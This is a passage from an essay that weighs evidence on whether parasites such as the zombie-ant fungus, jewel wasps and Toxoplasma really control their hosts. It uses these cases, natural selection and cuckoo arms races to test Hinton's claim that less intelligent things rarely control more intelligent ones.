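The researchers then built two pens in a lagoon in Santa Barbara and put 95 infected and 53 uninfected fish in each. Netting kept herons and egrets out of one pen, but they could feed in the other. After 20 days the covered pen had lost only four infected and three uninfected fish, so few were escaping or dying of other causes. In the open pen the birds had taken mostly infected fish. According to the summary in *Experimental Infections with Euhaplorchis californiensis and a Small Cyathocotylid Increase Conspicuous Behaviors* (Weinersmith, Nadler and colleagues,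 2023), the birds were 10 to 30 times as likely to eat an infected fish as an uninfected one.

The direction of that result is convincing, but its size is less certain. The open pen lost only four uninfected fish, one more than the covered pen, so birds may have eaten very few of them, and a ratio with such a small denominator can't be precise. The infected and uninfected fish also came from different places and could have differed in other ways. To address this second problem, Weinersmith and colleagues hatched fish in the laboratory and repeatedly infected some of them as they grew. Infection increased conspicuous behaviour, but only 1.8-fold, compared with the fourfold difference in the 1996 study. The researchers suggest that the effect may be greatest during a predator's attack, which their experiment did not include.

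*The influence of non-host predators on parasite-induced behavioral changes* describes New Zealand snails infected with a *Microphallus* fluke. The infected snails stay on top of rocks late into the morning, when the ducks and other waterfowl that the fluke needs to reach are feeding most, and then move down. The study examines whether fish, which eat the snails but don't host the fluke, could have shaped this timing.

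### Manipulation or just illness?

Sick animals often behave oddly, and sometimes this helps a parasite by chance. According to *Behavioral Immunity in Insects*, a change in an infected animal's behaviour may benefit the parasite, the host or both, or it may be a "boring by-product" that benefits neither.

Robert Poulin, a parasitologist at the University of Otago and a co-author of the earwig study, proposed four criteria in a 1995 review for deciding whether such a change is an adaptation. The change should be complex, with several parts unlikely to fit together by chance. It should look designed for its purpose, as the snails' timetable does in matching the birds' feeding times. Similar changes should have evolved separately in unrelated parasites, as water-seeking did with hairworms and the earwig's nematode. Finally, someone should have shown that the change improves survival or reproduction.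 For parasites that pass from prey to predator, biologists have largely treated apparent design and experiments on transmission as strong support for adaptation, according to *Laser-based selective killing of a manipulative parasite reveals partial reversibility*.

Of Poulin's criteria, the ant fungus meets complexity very well, and the killifish fluke has the best evidence on transmission. The *egt* experiment on the caterpillar virus tested whether a particular parasite gene causes the change in behaviour, which is not one of Poulin's criteria. *Divergent Behavioral Phenotypes and Transcriptomic Reprogramming in Lymantria dispar Larvae*, from April 2026, also found that a virus, a bacterium and a fungus produce different behaviour in the same species of caterpillar. This suggests that climbing is not simply a result of being sick, because then all three should have caused it.

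Nest desertion in paper wasps may not be manipulation, although for years it looked like it. Wasps infected by *Xenos vesparum*, an insect that grows inside them, desert their nests, but *Zombies without puppeteers*, published in September 2026, reports that sterile nylon implants also made wasps more likely to leave. Nylon secretes nothing and has no genes to spread, so injury or an immune reaction may be enough to explain the behaviour. On that evidence, the desertion is neither complex nor specially designed. It could still help the parasite if deserting wasps go where the parasites mate, but the paper notes that such a benefit would not explain what causes the desertion.

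In other cases, it is harder to tell whether the parasite steers its host or the change in behaviour is a side effect of infection. Eye flukes cloud the lenses of round gobies, and Flink, Behrens and Svensson (2017), in *Consequences of eye fluke infection on anti-predator behaviours in invasive round gobies*, found that fish with cloudier lenses reacted less to a simulated bird attack. Their boldness and use of shelter did not decline. Poor eyesight alone would explain these results, because a fish that can't see a bird won't flee from it. Sticklebacks with tapeworms take more risks, perhaps because the worm leaves them hungry. In one earlier experiment, uninfected fish behaved much the same way after three days without food. *How cunning is the puppet-master?* found evidence against the hunger explanation, as its infected fish were still bold when they had just eaten their fill.

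### The five questions for the ant and the cockroach

To count as having a goal, a parasite should get the same result by different routes. The wasp does this when she stings a cockroach in the neck. Where her stinger goes in depends on how she first caught the cockroach, and it reaches the brain even though it passes through different tissue each time. Infected ants also take different routes to much the same height, but random wandering and frequent falls would explain that without a goal. A better test would be to carry an infected ant back up to the canopy and see whether it came down again.

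The evidence for feedback is much better for the wasp than for the fungus. When experimenters had removed a cockroach's brain, the wasp's sting to the head often lasted at least ten times as long, because the wasp kept searching for the missing brain. The ant's convulsions are the closest thing to a correction by the fungus, since they make an ant that has climbed fall. But Hughes and colleagues describe the convulsions as irregularly spaced, and a real correction would come when the ant climbed too high.

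Both hosts perform a very narrow range of acts. The wasp can choose which burrow to lead the cockroach to, but the ant bites a leaf only once. Another parasite, the lancet liver fluke, can make its host repeat an act. *Ant brain metabolomics reveals contrasting purine and amine dynamics* describes how ants with a single larva in a nerve cluster in the head clamp onto plants in the cool hours, when grazing animals are more likely to swallow them. The effect is temporary and reversible, but the ant performs the same act every time.

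These parasites look strongest at overcoming their hosts' resistance, and Ashby's law helps to explain why. A wasp could never match every move of a healthy cockroach, but her venom takes most of those moves away. Locked jaws do the same to the ant. The fungus's success rate should be treated as lower than it appears, though, because Hughes and colleagues found their infected ants already wandering near the ground. An ant that had resisted the fungus up in the canopy would not have been in the sample.

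Only the parasites benefit, since the fungus spreads and the larva eats while both hosts die. A worker ant is sterile, so it loses no offspring, but the spores fall where its nestmates forage and can infect them.

By these answers, the jewel wasp does control the cockroach, at least while the cockroach is walking. But nobody has shown that a wasp is less intelligent than a cockroach, so this is poor evidence against Hinton. The fungus is certainly less intelligent than the ant and influences it enormously, but the evidence that it corrects the ant's behaviour is weak.

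Neither the fungus nor the wasp could put its host to a new use. Hairworms can adjust little even when the old use stops working, since the mantises on the asphalt keep walking and the worms die inside them.

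## Toxoplasma and other infections in mammals and people

*Toxoplasma gondii*, the single-celled parasite that Scientific American described as taking over its host's brain, infects mammals, including people. On average, about 26 per cent of people worldwide have antibodies to it, with estimates ranging from 0.5 to 87.7 per cent, according to *The role of parasite-produced dopamine in Toxoplasma gondii-altered host behaviour* (Calvo-Urbano, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025). Most infected people never notice. If the parasite did control people, it would be a much better answer to Hinton than the ant fungus, because the more intelligent party would be human.

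### Why a fearless mouse would help the parasite

*Toxoplasma* can live in any warm-blooded animal but reproduces sexually only in the guts of cats, from house cats to lions. The cat's droppings contain millions of tough, egg-like capsules called oocysts. *Fallow deer approaching humans are more likely to be seropositive* notes that these can survive for months or years in cool, moist conditions. If a mouse swallows some, the parasite multiplies quickly and spreads through the mouse's body until the immune system responds, then changes into a slow-growing form inside cysts in the muscles and brain. If a cat eats the mouse, the cycle starts again.

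Vyas (2015), in *Mechanisms of Host Behavioral Change in Toxoplasma gondii Rodent Association*, explains that reaching a cat lets the parasite reproduce sexually, which mixes the genes of different parasites. It also lets the parasite produce oocysts, which can infect plant-eating animals that wouldn't catch it from meat. A parasite gene that made mice easier for cats to catch could therefore become more common.

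However, *Toxoplasma* can survive for some time without cats. Joanne Webster, a parasitologist at the Royal Veterinary College in London, tested wild rats that had bred in an outdoor enclosure for about three years with no direct exposure to cats. About 35 per cent had antibodies to the parasite, the same share as among free-living rats. In *Who makes the decisions?*, Webster (2025) recalls that mothers had most likely infected their young before birth. A parasite that can spread this way benefits less from making rats fearless, though it still has to reach a cat to produce oocysts.

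### Rats, mice and the smell of cats

*Fatal attraction in rats infected with Toxoplasma gondii* (Berdoy, Webster and Macdonald, 2000) describes the best-known experiment, which tested whether infected rats still avoided places that smelled of cats. The researchers put each rat in an outdoor pen two metres square, with a nest box in every corner. One box smelled of the rat itself, one of fresh woodchips and water, one of cat urine and one of rabbit urine. The researchers moved the smells around between tests and filmed the rats for ten hours a night. Someone who did not know which rats had the parasite then watched 670 hours of video.

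Uninfected rats strongly avoided the cat's corner, but infected rats did not, and some preferred it. Laboratory rats avoid cat urine even when their ancestors have not met a cat for hundreds of generations, so the infection seemed to have removed an innate fear.

Webster had reasons to doubt that the rats were simply ill. In earlier work, infected rats had been more active than uninfected ones, whereas a sick rat might be expected to stay in its burrow. Infected rats also did as well as uninfected ones in contests for rank and mates. The same wild rats carried other parasites that would have died if a predator had eaten their host, and those parasites did not produce these changes.

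Vyas, Kim and colleagues (2007), in *Behavioral changes induced by Toxoplasma infection of rodents*, measured the effect more exactly. They put bobcat urine in one quarter of a circular arena and rabbit urine in the opposite quarter, then calculated:

time near bobcat urine ÷ (time near bobcat urine + time near rabbit urine)

An animal with no preference scores 0.5. Ten uninfected rats averaged 0.345 and ten infected ones averaged 0.611, a mild attraction to the bobcat. Uninfected mice averaged 0.144 and infected mice 0.435, so the infected mice had lost most of their aversion but were not attracted. The infected rats still learned to fear a tone paired with an electric shock, and they were as wary of open spaces as uninfected rats. Vyas and colleagues concluded that the infection affected the fear of cats but not other fears.

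In a much less famous result of theirs, infected rats avoided that quarter almost completely when the urine was replaced with a towel and collar that smelled of a cat. Infected rats scored 0.075, against 0.056 for uninfected rats. There were only five rats in each group, and infected mice did prefer a cat's collar in a similar test. But if the result holds for rats, the infection makes them careless about a faint cat smell and has little effect when the smell is strong.

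Boillat, Hammoudi and colleagues in Geneva challenged this account in *Neuroinflammation-Associated Aspecific Manipulation of Mouse Predator Fear by Toxoplasma gondii* (2020). They also found that infected mice were attracted to bobcat urine when it was the only new smell available. They then let mice choose among four chambers smelling of bobcat, fox, guinea pig and the mouse's own bedding. Infected mice left their bedding more readily than uninfected ones, but they spent the extra time with the fox and guinea pig smells and showed no particular interest in the bobcat smell.

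The infected mice were careless about other things too. When the researchers put an anaesthetised rat in the arena, uninfected mice stayed in their hiding place, while infected mice were more willing to come out. The infected mice also walked up to an experimenter's gloved hand and touched it. A test that uses only cat urine can't distinguish attraction to cats from a general loss of caution.

Boillat and colleagues linked the change to inflammation in the brain. Mice with more cysts were bolder and had higher levels of the chemical signals that accompany inflammation. Mice infected with weakened strains that left few cysts behaved much more like uninfected animals. The cysts were spread widely and unevenly through the brain, in different places in different mice, so it is unlikely that the parasite settles in a "fear of cats" circuit. Vyas and colleagues had found about twice as many cysts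 per cubic millimetre in the amygdala, a region important for fear, as elsewhere, but the difference was statistically significant only after they sorted the nine brain regions into three groups.

The parasite *Eimeria vermiformis*, which Boillat and colleagues also discuss, is the most awkward comparison for the manipulation theory. It lives in the guts of mice and has no second host, so it doesn't need a predator to eat the mouse. Infected mice still avoid predators less. Some loss of caution may therefore be a common result of infection, whether or not the parasite gains from it.

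Defenders of the original finding reply that mice are the wrong animal to test. Calvo-Urbano, Webster and colleagues point out that *Toxoplasma* often makes laboratory mice ill, sometimes so badly that they run in circles with their heads tilted. Infected rats usually stay healthy. Webster also cites experiments in which infected rats reacted normally to the urine of dogs, mink and foxes.

The 2025 experiment by Calvo-Urbano and colleagues used 85 rats. The parasite makes an enzyme that helps produce dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in movement and motivation, and the researchers engineered two strains to make extra enzyme. Among rats infected with the engineered strains, those whose strain made more of the enzyme spent more time in the cat's corner. This is good evidence that the enzyme contributes. Yet the ordinary parasite, which makes a normal amount, had the largest effect. The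 researchers suspect that genetic engineering weakens parasites in general. They may be right, but something besides the enzyme must also matter.

There is still a reasonable case that the parasite changes how rats respond to cats in particular, but in mice a general loss of caution fits the evidence better. That loss could still be an adaptation, because a careless mouse is easier for a cat to catch even if it is also careless around foxes. Boillat and colleagues add that being eaten by other predators could help the parasite too, since it can multiply in them asexually. But a general loss of caution lacks the complexity that Poulin looked for in an adaptation, so it is harder to tell apart from illness.

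None of these experiments let a cat hunt the rodents. Webster thought this would be unethical and used the smell of urine instead. The evidence that the change helps the parasite reach its next host is therefore weaker than for the killifish, which birds actually ate.

There is also little sign that the parasite adjusts its influence in response to what the mouse does. *Mice Infected with Low-Virulence Strains of Toxoplasma gondii Lose Their Innate Aversion* (Ingram, Goodrich and colleagues, 2013) reports that mice still had no aversion to cat urine after their bodies had cleared most of the parasites. A parasite that has mostly gone can't be correcting the mouse's behaviour from moment to moment, so a lasting change in the brain, made early in the infection, would explain the result better.

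### Hyenas near lions and wolves near cougars

Studies of wild animals avoid the artificial smells and small pens of experiments, but researchers don't choose which animals get infected. Gering, Laubach and colleagues (2021), in *Toxoplasma gondii infections are associated with costly boldness toward felids*, combined blood tests from 166 spotted hyenas in Kenya with three decades of field observations. Lions are a leading cause of death for these hyenas and can host the sexual stage of the parasite.

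In a comparison of eight infected hyena cubs with seven uninfected ones, the infected cubs went closer to lions. Gering and colleagues compared the square roots of the distances, and the difference they found means that a cub that would otherwise have stopped 100 metres from a lion would have stopped at about 46 metres. Among 109 older hyenas, infection made no clear difference. The researchers suggest that experienced animals may be better at judging threats and holding back, in which case learning could offset the parasite's effect.

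The deaths suggest the same pattern, though the numbers are even smaller. Among hyenas whose cause of death was known, lions had killed all five that were infected as cubs but only one of the six that were uninfected as cubs. When the researchers included hyenas of all ages, 33 in total, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

The parasite may not gain anything from these deaths, because lions rarely eat the hyenas they kill. A lion might still pick up the parasite from blood or tissue during the fight, or vultures might carry it away from the carcass. Gering and colleagues also consider "collateral manipulation", in which a trait that evolved because of its effect on rodents happens to affect hyenas as well. Their data can't distinguish this from an adaptation to hyenas or a side effect of brain inflammation. They tested each hyena's blood at only one point in its life,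 so they could not check whether it became bolder after infection.

Meyer, Cassidy and colleagues (2022), in *Parasitic infection increases risk-taking in a social, intermediate host carnivore*, studied Toxoplasma infection in 229 grey wolves in Yellowstone National Park, using 26 years of records. They found infection in 36 per cent of the wolves that had left their pack and 18 per cent of those that had not. After allowing for sex, location and how long they had followed each wolf, they estimated that infection multiplied the odds of leaving by about 11. They also estimated that it multiplied the odds of becoming a pack leader by 46.

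Many news reports have quoted the second number, but it is extremely uncertain. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from no effect to a factor of about 2,100. The interval for leaving the pack runs from 1.3 to about 100. When the blood samples were taken, 24 per cent of leaders and 30 per cent of subordinates were infected, although some of the subordinates will have become leaders later. Infection was not clearly linked to approaching people or cars, or to being killed by humans or other wolves.

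Wolves whose territories overlapped more with cougars were also more likely to be infected, as would be expected, since cougars are the cats that shed the parasite there. But a bold wolf that travels widely may meet more cougar droppings, so boldness could lead to infection instead of resulting from it. *Toxoplasma gondii in Wild Cervids and Wild Canids*, a review from July 2026, warns against treating the Yellowstone result as proof of manipulation, because age, habitat or exposure to cougars might account for it. Becoming a pack leader also usually improves a wolf's chances of breeding, so if infection does make wolves more likely to lead, it may help them in this respect.

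Infection can also make an animal easier prey for a predator that is useless to the parasite. Webster mentions Californian sea otters, in which moderate or severe brain inflammation from *Toxoplasma* was associated with a 3.7-fold higher risk of shark attack. Sharks are not among the parasite's warm-blooded hosts, which include the cats it needs for sexual reproduction.

### What the infection does to people

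Much of the interest in whether Toxoplasma affects human behaviour comes from the work of Jaroslav Flegr, a biologist at Charles University in Prague. In one of his studies, people with the dormant infection had a risk of traffic accidents 2.65 times as high as uninfected people, according to the review *Latent Toxoplasmosis and Human*. The odds rose with antibody levels, from 1.86 times those of uninfected people at low levels to 16 times at the highest.

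A weakness of such studies is that they start with people who have had accidents and look for the infection afterwards. Flegr, Klose and colleagues (2009) improved on this in *Increased incidence of traffic accidents in Toxoplasma-infected military drivers*. They tested 3,890 Czech conscripts for the parasite, followed their driving records, and again found more accidents among infected drivers. Flegr's group has also reported slower reactions in infected people, which would be enough to cause accidents even if the infection made nobody bolder.

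Results from other countries are very mixed. The Turkish figures below come from the same review. The Mexican figures come from *Seroepidemiology of Toxoplasma gondii infection in drivers involved in road traffic accidents*, which compared 159 drivers who had been in accidents with 164 who had not. The Iranian figures come from *Latent toxoplasmosis, Cytomegalovirus, and Herpes Simplex Virus infections*, a 2024 study that compared 88 motorcyclists who had survived accidents with 88 who had not had one.

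| Place | Infected, among people in accidents | Infected, among the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 32.4% | 8.6% |
| Guadalajara, Mexico | 34% | 36% |
| Jahrom, Iran | 12.5% | 25% |

The Mexican study gives Flegr some support, since infected drivers who had been in accidents had higher antibody levels than infected drivers who had not. In Iran, the infection was half as common among motorcyclists who had crashed as in the comparison group. That comparison was small, and its result is probably misleading, since the parasite is unlikely to protect motorcyclists.

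The largest recent study is *Health Outcomes Associated with Asymptomatic Toxoplasma gondii Seropositivity in Young Adults*, published in March 2026. It matched infected young adults nationwide with uninfected ones and followed both groups. Infected people had a 22 per cent higher rate of motor accidents, a 27 per cent higher rate of accidents at work and an 82 per cent higher rate of suicide attempts. Alcohol dependence was more than twice as common among them.

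These differences are modest for accidents and larger for suicide attempts and alcohol, but they remain correlations. People catch *Toxoplasma* from undercooked meat, soil, water and cat droppings, so their diet, work and housing affect their chances of infection. The same circumstances may affect how much they drink or how dangerous their job is. Drinking also causes accidents, so the outcomes are not independent evidence for a single effect of the parasite.

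In *Is Toxoplasma Gondii Infection Related to Brain and Behavior Impairments in Humans?*, Sugden, Moffitt and colleagues (2016) studied a group not selected for illness or bad driving. The Dunedin study has followed 1,037 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973 since early childhood. Of these, 837 had a blood test for *Toxoplasma* antibodies at age 38. Sugden and colleagues compared the results with psychiatric interviews, police records, accident insurance claims, tests of memory and attention, and personality ratings from people who knew the participants well.

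They found little difference between infected and uninfected people. Suicide attempts were slightly more common among infected people, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Infected people did worse on one of 14 measures of mental performance. If the parasite had no effect and the measures were independent, the chance of at least one result significant at the 5 per cent level would still be 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51 per cent.

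The Dunedin result doesn't prove that the infection is harmless. A group of 837 people will include few with schizophrenia, which an earlier analysis of 38 studies had linked to the parasite with an odds ratio of 2.7, and a study of that size could easily miss a 22 per cent rise in road accidents. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that *Toxoplasma* takes over people's brains. If a parasite controlled much of what its hosts did, police records, insurance claims and friends' opinions would surely show some sign of it.

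The reported effects also differ between men and women in ways that don't suggest a common purpose. *Fatal Attraction Phenomenon in Humans*, another study from Flegr's group, found that infected men rated the smell of cat urine more pleasant than uninfected men did, while infected women rated it less pleasant than uninfected women did. *Toxoplasma gondii and suicidal behaviour*, a 2025 review, describes a study of 1,000 healthy adults in which infected women scored higher on reactive aggression. Infected men did not, but those aged 60 or under scored higher on impulsive sensation-seeking.

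If Toxoplasma does change how people behave, the change is probably a by-product of its effects on rodents. The parasites in someone's brain can reach a cat only if a cat eats that person, and otherwise almost their only way out is from a pregnant woman to her child. Accidents would therefore not help to spread a parasite gene that made drivers reckless. It might still spread because of what it does in rodents, and affect people because mammals' brains use similar chemicals. Webster calls such side effects "constraint", to distinguish them from manipulation.

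People may not always have been dead-end hosts for *Toxoplasma*. Leopards and other big cats ate some of our ancestors, and Meyer and colleagues note that infection has also been associated with risk-taking in chimpanzees, which leopards still hunt. An effect that once helped the parasite could have persisted after it stopped being useful. In a modern city, however, any such effect is at most influence, not host manipulation.

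### Rabies and the coronavirus

Rabies is a more convincing case of a germ changing a mammal's behaviour to its own advantage. The virus travels along the nerves to the brain and enters the saliva. An infected dog may become restless and aggressive, and when it bites another animal it passes the virus on. Webster writes that when she began her work, researchers had documented little manipulation in mammals, with rabies the "notable exception".

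The virus does not determine what a rabid dog attacks, and the dog may bite a stick as readily as another dog. People with rabies can also become agitated, and painful throat spasms may make them afraid to drink, but they almost never infect anyone else, so humans are a dead end for the virus, as they are for *Toxoplasma*.

Withers offered the coronavirus as an answer to Hinton, and it affected behaviour in two ways. Infection made people cough, which spread the virus. Lockdowns kept people at home, including millions who had never caught it, and slowed its spread. Only the cough could count as host manipulation, and even that is a normal way for the body to clear its airways.

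A useful test for steering is whether the behaviour depends on knowing about the germ. An infected mouse walks out of its hiding place without knowing that *Toxoplasma* exists. People closed schools in 2020 because they knew about the virus and were trying to stop it, even if they hated having to do so. Withers is right that something with no intelligence changed how billions of people lived, but the weather can do that too, so the change alone doesn't show that the virus steered them.

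### What people did about the guinea worm

The guinea worm gets people to do something that helps it reproduce. Its larvae live in tiny water fleas, which people swallow when they drink from ponds. About a year later a female worm, sometimes a metre long, starts to come out through a burning blister, usually on the leg or foot. When the person puts the leg in cold water to relieve the pain, the worm releases hundreds of thousands of larvae, often into the pond that the village drinks from.

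The worm can steer people without access to the brain because they respond sensibly to pain. This stopped working once people understood it. There is no vaccine, and no drug kills the worm, so the eradication campaign has relied mainly on persuading people to strain their drinking water through fine cloth and keep anyone with an emerging worm out of the pond. Health workers also clean and bandage the wound while they wind the worm out slowly, and treat some ponds with a chemical that kills the water fleas.

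About 3.5 million people a year were catching Guinea worm in 1986, when the Carter Center took up the campaign against it. There were 15 human cases in 2024 and 10 in 2025. The blister still burns as much, but people who know that soaking it in a pond releases larvae into the water can use a bucket instead.

Ashby's law helps to explain the guinea worm's collapse. The worm had one way of getting its larvae into the water, and people found several ways to block it. A rat can't do the same to *Toxoplasma*, because it doesn't know that it is infected and no other rat can tell it. Dogs have the same difficulty with the guinea worm, and they now account for many more infections than people do. People can't explain to dogs why they should stay out of ponds, so owners in Chad tie up their infected dogs until the worm has come out.

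## Natural selection as the source of the steering

A fungus can bring an ant down to a leaf, where the ant dies in damp air at a height that suits the fungus. The fungus doesn't plan this, and it can't learn from its mistakes because it infects only one ant. Biologists explain this by natural selection. Fungi whose ants died in suitable places left more descendants than fungi whose ants died elsewhere. This makes it unclear whether the fungus or selection steers the ant.

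### Genes that act on another body

An organism's phenotype is the set of traits that its genes help to produce, such as its shape, colour and behaviour. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Dawkins argued that biologists had no good reason to exclude genes' effects outside the organism's body. A beaver's genes affect its teeth, but they also affect how it builds its dam, and therefore the size of the lake behind it. If some beavers' genes lead them to build better dams and so raise more young, selection can improve dams just as it improves teeth.

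The same reasoning applies to parasites. The ant's jaws make the death grip, but if genetic differences lead some fungi to cause a firmer grip than others, the grip can evolve as a trait of the fungus. Biologists have rarely traced such an effect to a single gene. The *egt* gene of the spongy moth virus is one of the few exceptions.

A parasite can appear to time its actions cleverly without knowing what it is doing. Many parasitic worms grow inside one animal until they are able to survive in the predator that eats it. If the predator eats the host too early, the worm dies, so a planner would keep the host safe at first and put it in danger later. *The Evolution and Ecology of Host Manipulation in Helminth Parasites* (Hafer‐Hahmann, 2026) pooled 1,635 measurements from 207 studies of such worms. Worms that were ready to move on made their hosts easier prey by an average of 0.72 standard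 deviations, while those that weren't ready had an average effect of 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero.

Selection seems to have produced the second half of the plan much more reliably than the first. But a fully grown worm may just make its host sicker than a small one does, and Hafer‐Hahmann counted any change that would plausibly help a worm, whether or not it had evolved for that purpose. Less precise studies also tended to report larger effects, which may mean some weaker results went unpublished.

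### How a small advantage spreads

Suppose a worm has to get from a fish into a bird, and each fish carries one worm. Of every 1,000 ordinary worms, 100 reach a bird. A mutation makes the fish surface slightly more often, so that 105 of every 1,000 worms with the mutation reach a bird. All worms that get there leave equally many offspring, which inherit the gene. The ratio of worms with the gene to worms without it then grows by a factor of 105 ÷ 100 = 1.05 in each generation:

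ratio after *t* generations = starting ratio × 1.05ᵗ

If 1 worm in 10,000 has the gene to begin with, it spreads like this:

| Generation | Share of worms with the gene |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.3% |
| 200 | 63% |
| 300 | 99.6% |

The gene hardly seems to spread for the first hundred generations, and then it spreads quickly. At one generation a year, most worms would carry it in less than two centuries. Manipulation has had far longer to develop. Del Giudice (2019), in *Invisible Designers*, notes that fossil ants show fungi and worms were already using today's methods 30 to 50 million years ago.

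Once the first mutation is common, a second one, perhaps one that makes the fish flash its belly, can spread in the same way. A complicated method can therefore build up from simple changes, as long as each one helps the parasite reproduce when it appears. The first change may be a side effect of infection. The review *Neural strategies in parasitic manipulation* suggests that true manipulation may evolve from such side effects, so the two explanations that biologists argue over could both be right about the same parasite at different times.

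In this example, worms with the gene compete with other worms, not with the fish. *Survival of the feces*, a paper about a lungworm of cane toads, says that parasites that manipulate their hosts might leave more offspring than others of their own species. If a fish carried many worms, those without the gene would also reach the bird, and the gene would spread more slowly or not at all. Del Giudice describes this as a problem for the popular idea that gut bacteria control what people eat. A bacterium that used resources to cause a craving would have to share the food with competitors that hadn't helped cause it.

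The gene would also fail if surfacing fish attracted too many of the wrong predators, and it would gain little where birds already ate most of the fish. Hafer‐Hahmann found only one field study that had tested ideas like these. There, small crustaceans called gammarids tended to show less manipulation where there were more of the fish that their parasites needed to reach. In Hafer‐Hahmann's own analysis, such ecological factors had weak or inconsistent effects, so biologists can explain how manipulation could spread much better than they can predict where it will.

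### Is selection an intelligence?

The half-joking LessWrong post that proposed cats as a model for AI started an argument in its comments about whether natural selection is the source of the steering. Its author listed "evolutionary pressure is an intelligence we need to model" among the claims meant seriously. The author credited evolutionary pressure with intentionality but not sentience, and imagined a separate alien mind behind each species, bargaining with the others.

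A commenter objected that natural selection is "a pressure, like air pressure or water pressure, not an intelligence." On this view, selection has no agency, and it looks clever because nobody sees the failures, which are dead. The commenter's example was group living in spiders, which has evolved at least twenty times and keeps dying out, probably because of inbreeding. A planner would have noticed the problem after the first few attempts, but selection favours whatever helps spiders breed now, even if it ruins their descendants.

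The cat post's author answered that the two of them barely disagreed. The author accepted that evolution lacks agency and foresight under some reasonable definitions, as long as nobody concludes that there is therefore something evolution can't do. That is sensible advice for predicting evolution, but the definition matters for the reply to Hinton, which depends on which party is less intelligent.

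Older pages on the same forum support the commenter's view. In *Stupidity of Evolution*, Vladimir_Nesov, Yudkowsky and Grognor call evolution an "optimizer without a brain" that searches slowly through a small part of what is possible. *Evolution as alien god* says that if evolution were a god, it would take a million years to invent a complex design and would let elephants starve when their last teeth wore out. The image was meant to stop readers from picturing a helpful spirit. The cat post borrows the alien god but presents it as a brilliant engineer.

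If intelligence means being able to model the world, plan and learn, natural selection has at most one of the three abilities. It has no model of an ant or a leaf, and it can't accept a loss now for a gain later. It does something like learning, because the genes of living fungi reflect what worked for their ancestors. It can find methods that no engineer would think of, but only through an enormous number of blind attempts, and calling that intelligence takes the word far beyond its usual meaning.

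The fungus is an awkward reply to Hinton whether or not natural selection counts as an intelligence. If selection is an intelligence, it has worked on steering ants for tens of millions of years, and the ant has not lost to something less capable. If selection isn't an intelligence or any other kind of agent, it has no goal for the ant. In that case the ant's behaviour has changed a great deal without a controller, as people's behaviour does when it rains.

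One way out of this dilemma is to say that the source of a method doesn't matter. The fungus might control the ant by methods that selection produced, just as a thermostat keeps a room warm without its designer's involvement. This is the critic's best reply, but it brings back the question of whether the fungus uses feedback, and the evidence that it does is weak.

Selection can't make these corrections for the fungus, because each ant yields only one result, the number of spores that found new hosts, and that result affects only later generations of fungi. Chin and colleagues' thermostat, which reads the temperature once a year, has the same problem. A host that can change its behaviour within its lifetime has a large advantage over such a slow process, as people showed when they learned to keep guinea worm sufferers out of ponds.

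### Cuckoos and the life-dinner principle

Hosts that can't learn about their parasites can still evolve. Ants that resist the fungus may help their colonies leave more descendants, so selection can also favour resistance in the ants. Dawkins and Krebs, in *Arms races between and within species* (1979), use the term "arms race" for the escalation that can follow when an adaptation on one side favours a counter-adaptation on the other. They asked what might put one side ahead, and used cuckoos and their hosts as an example of a race between unlike opponents.

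A common cuckoo lays its egg in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler, and leaves. The chick hatches, pushes the warblers' eggs out of the nest and begs for food until it is several times the size of the birds feeding it. Warblers have evolved to throw out eggs that look different from their own, and cuckoos have evolved to mimic the warblers' eggs. In some species targeted by such parasites, egg markings vary from one female to the next, so no single imitation can match them all.

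Many hosts are much worse at recognising the parasite's chick than its egg, although the chick looks nothing like their own. This is probably because throwing out the egg in time saves the whole brood, but once the chick has emptied the nest there is little left to save.

Dawkins and Krebs's "life-dinner principle" is that a rabbit runs faster than a fox because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. The side with more to lose should be under stronger selection and so evolve faster. A cuckoo has more to lose than its host. A chick that fails to fool its hosts dies, so every living cuckoo descends from cuckoos that all succeeded. A warbler that is fooled loses one brood and can often breed again. The website Frozen Evolution extends this to parasites in general, because a host that loses to a parasite usually loses only part of its reproduction.

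That argument doesn't work well for the killifish fluke, because a fish in a heron's stomach has lost everything too. It has also turned out to be less reliable than it sounds even for foxes and rabbits. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, put it into equations for the first time. They assumed that animals which live longer leave more offspring, and asked how much longer each side would live if it did slightly better in a chase. With some rearranging, their results come to this:

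selection on prey = share of prey deaths due to the predator ÷ *p*

selection on predators = share of predator deaths due to hunger ÷ *p*

Here *p* is the share of attacks that succeed. If foxes cause 5 per cent of rabbit deaths and hunger causes 20 per cent of fox deaths, selection for better hunting is four times as strong as selection for better escape, even though each successful chase kills a rabbit. Prey usually outnumber their predators, so a particular predator is often unlikely to kill a given animal. Dawkins had called this the "rare-enemy principle" in 1982, but nobody had worked out how the two principles combine.

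In a second model, McLean and colleagues let the running speeds of both predators and prey evolve. When prey greatly outnumbered predators, the predators sometimes became so fast that almost every attack succeeded. Prey never became so fast that almost every attack failed, because predators that nearly always fail come under very strong selection to improve. McLean and colleagues conclude that the life-dinner principle holds only if all else is equal, which it usually isn't.

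For foxes and rabbits, the two principles favor opposite sides, but for cuckoos and their hosts, both favor the cuckoo. A cuckoo must fool a host in every generation, while many warblers never meet a cuckoo, and those that do can often breed again. The same probably applies to the ant fungus, if most ants never catch it. *Behavioral Immunity in Insects* lists larger populations, shorter generations and more mutation as further advantages for parasites. All three help them adapt faster.

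The cuckoo chick does better on the five questions than the fungus. It begs harder when it is hungry, so it responds to what its hosts are doing, and it keeps them working for weeks. However, it controls only how they feed it, and nobody thinks a warbler is much more intelligent than a cuckoo.

Researchers have also tried to breed resistance into a host. *Behavior out of control* describes a 2019 experiment on copepods, tiny crustaceans whose parasite first makes them less active and later more active. The researchers bred one line for resistance to this change, one for susceptibility and one as a control. After three generations the measured change had become smaller in every line, and even in uninfected copepods, so the result isn't evidence of evolved resistance. It's not much evidence against it either, because three generations is a short time for selection to act. In the example of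 the worm and the bird, the gene would only go from 0.01 to 0.012 per cent in that time.

### Brains that are hard to hijack

The most elaborate manipulation by parasites is found in ants, snails and small crustaceans, and little of it in large mammals, which is odd if parasites have all these advantages. The psychologist Del Giudice suggests this is because brains have been evolving defences for hundreds of millions of years. The biologists Andrew Read and Victoria Braithwaite had raised this possibility in a 2012 afterword to a book chapter, but hardly anyone had followed it up.

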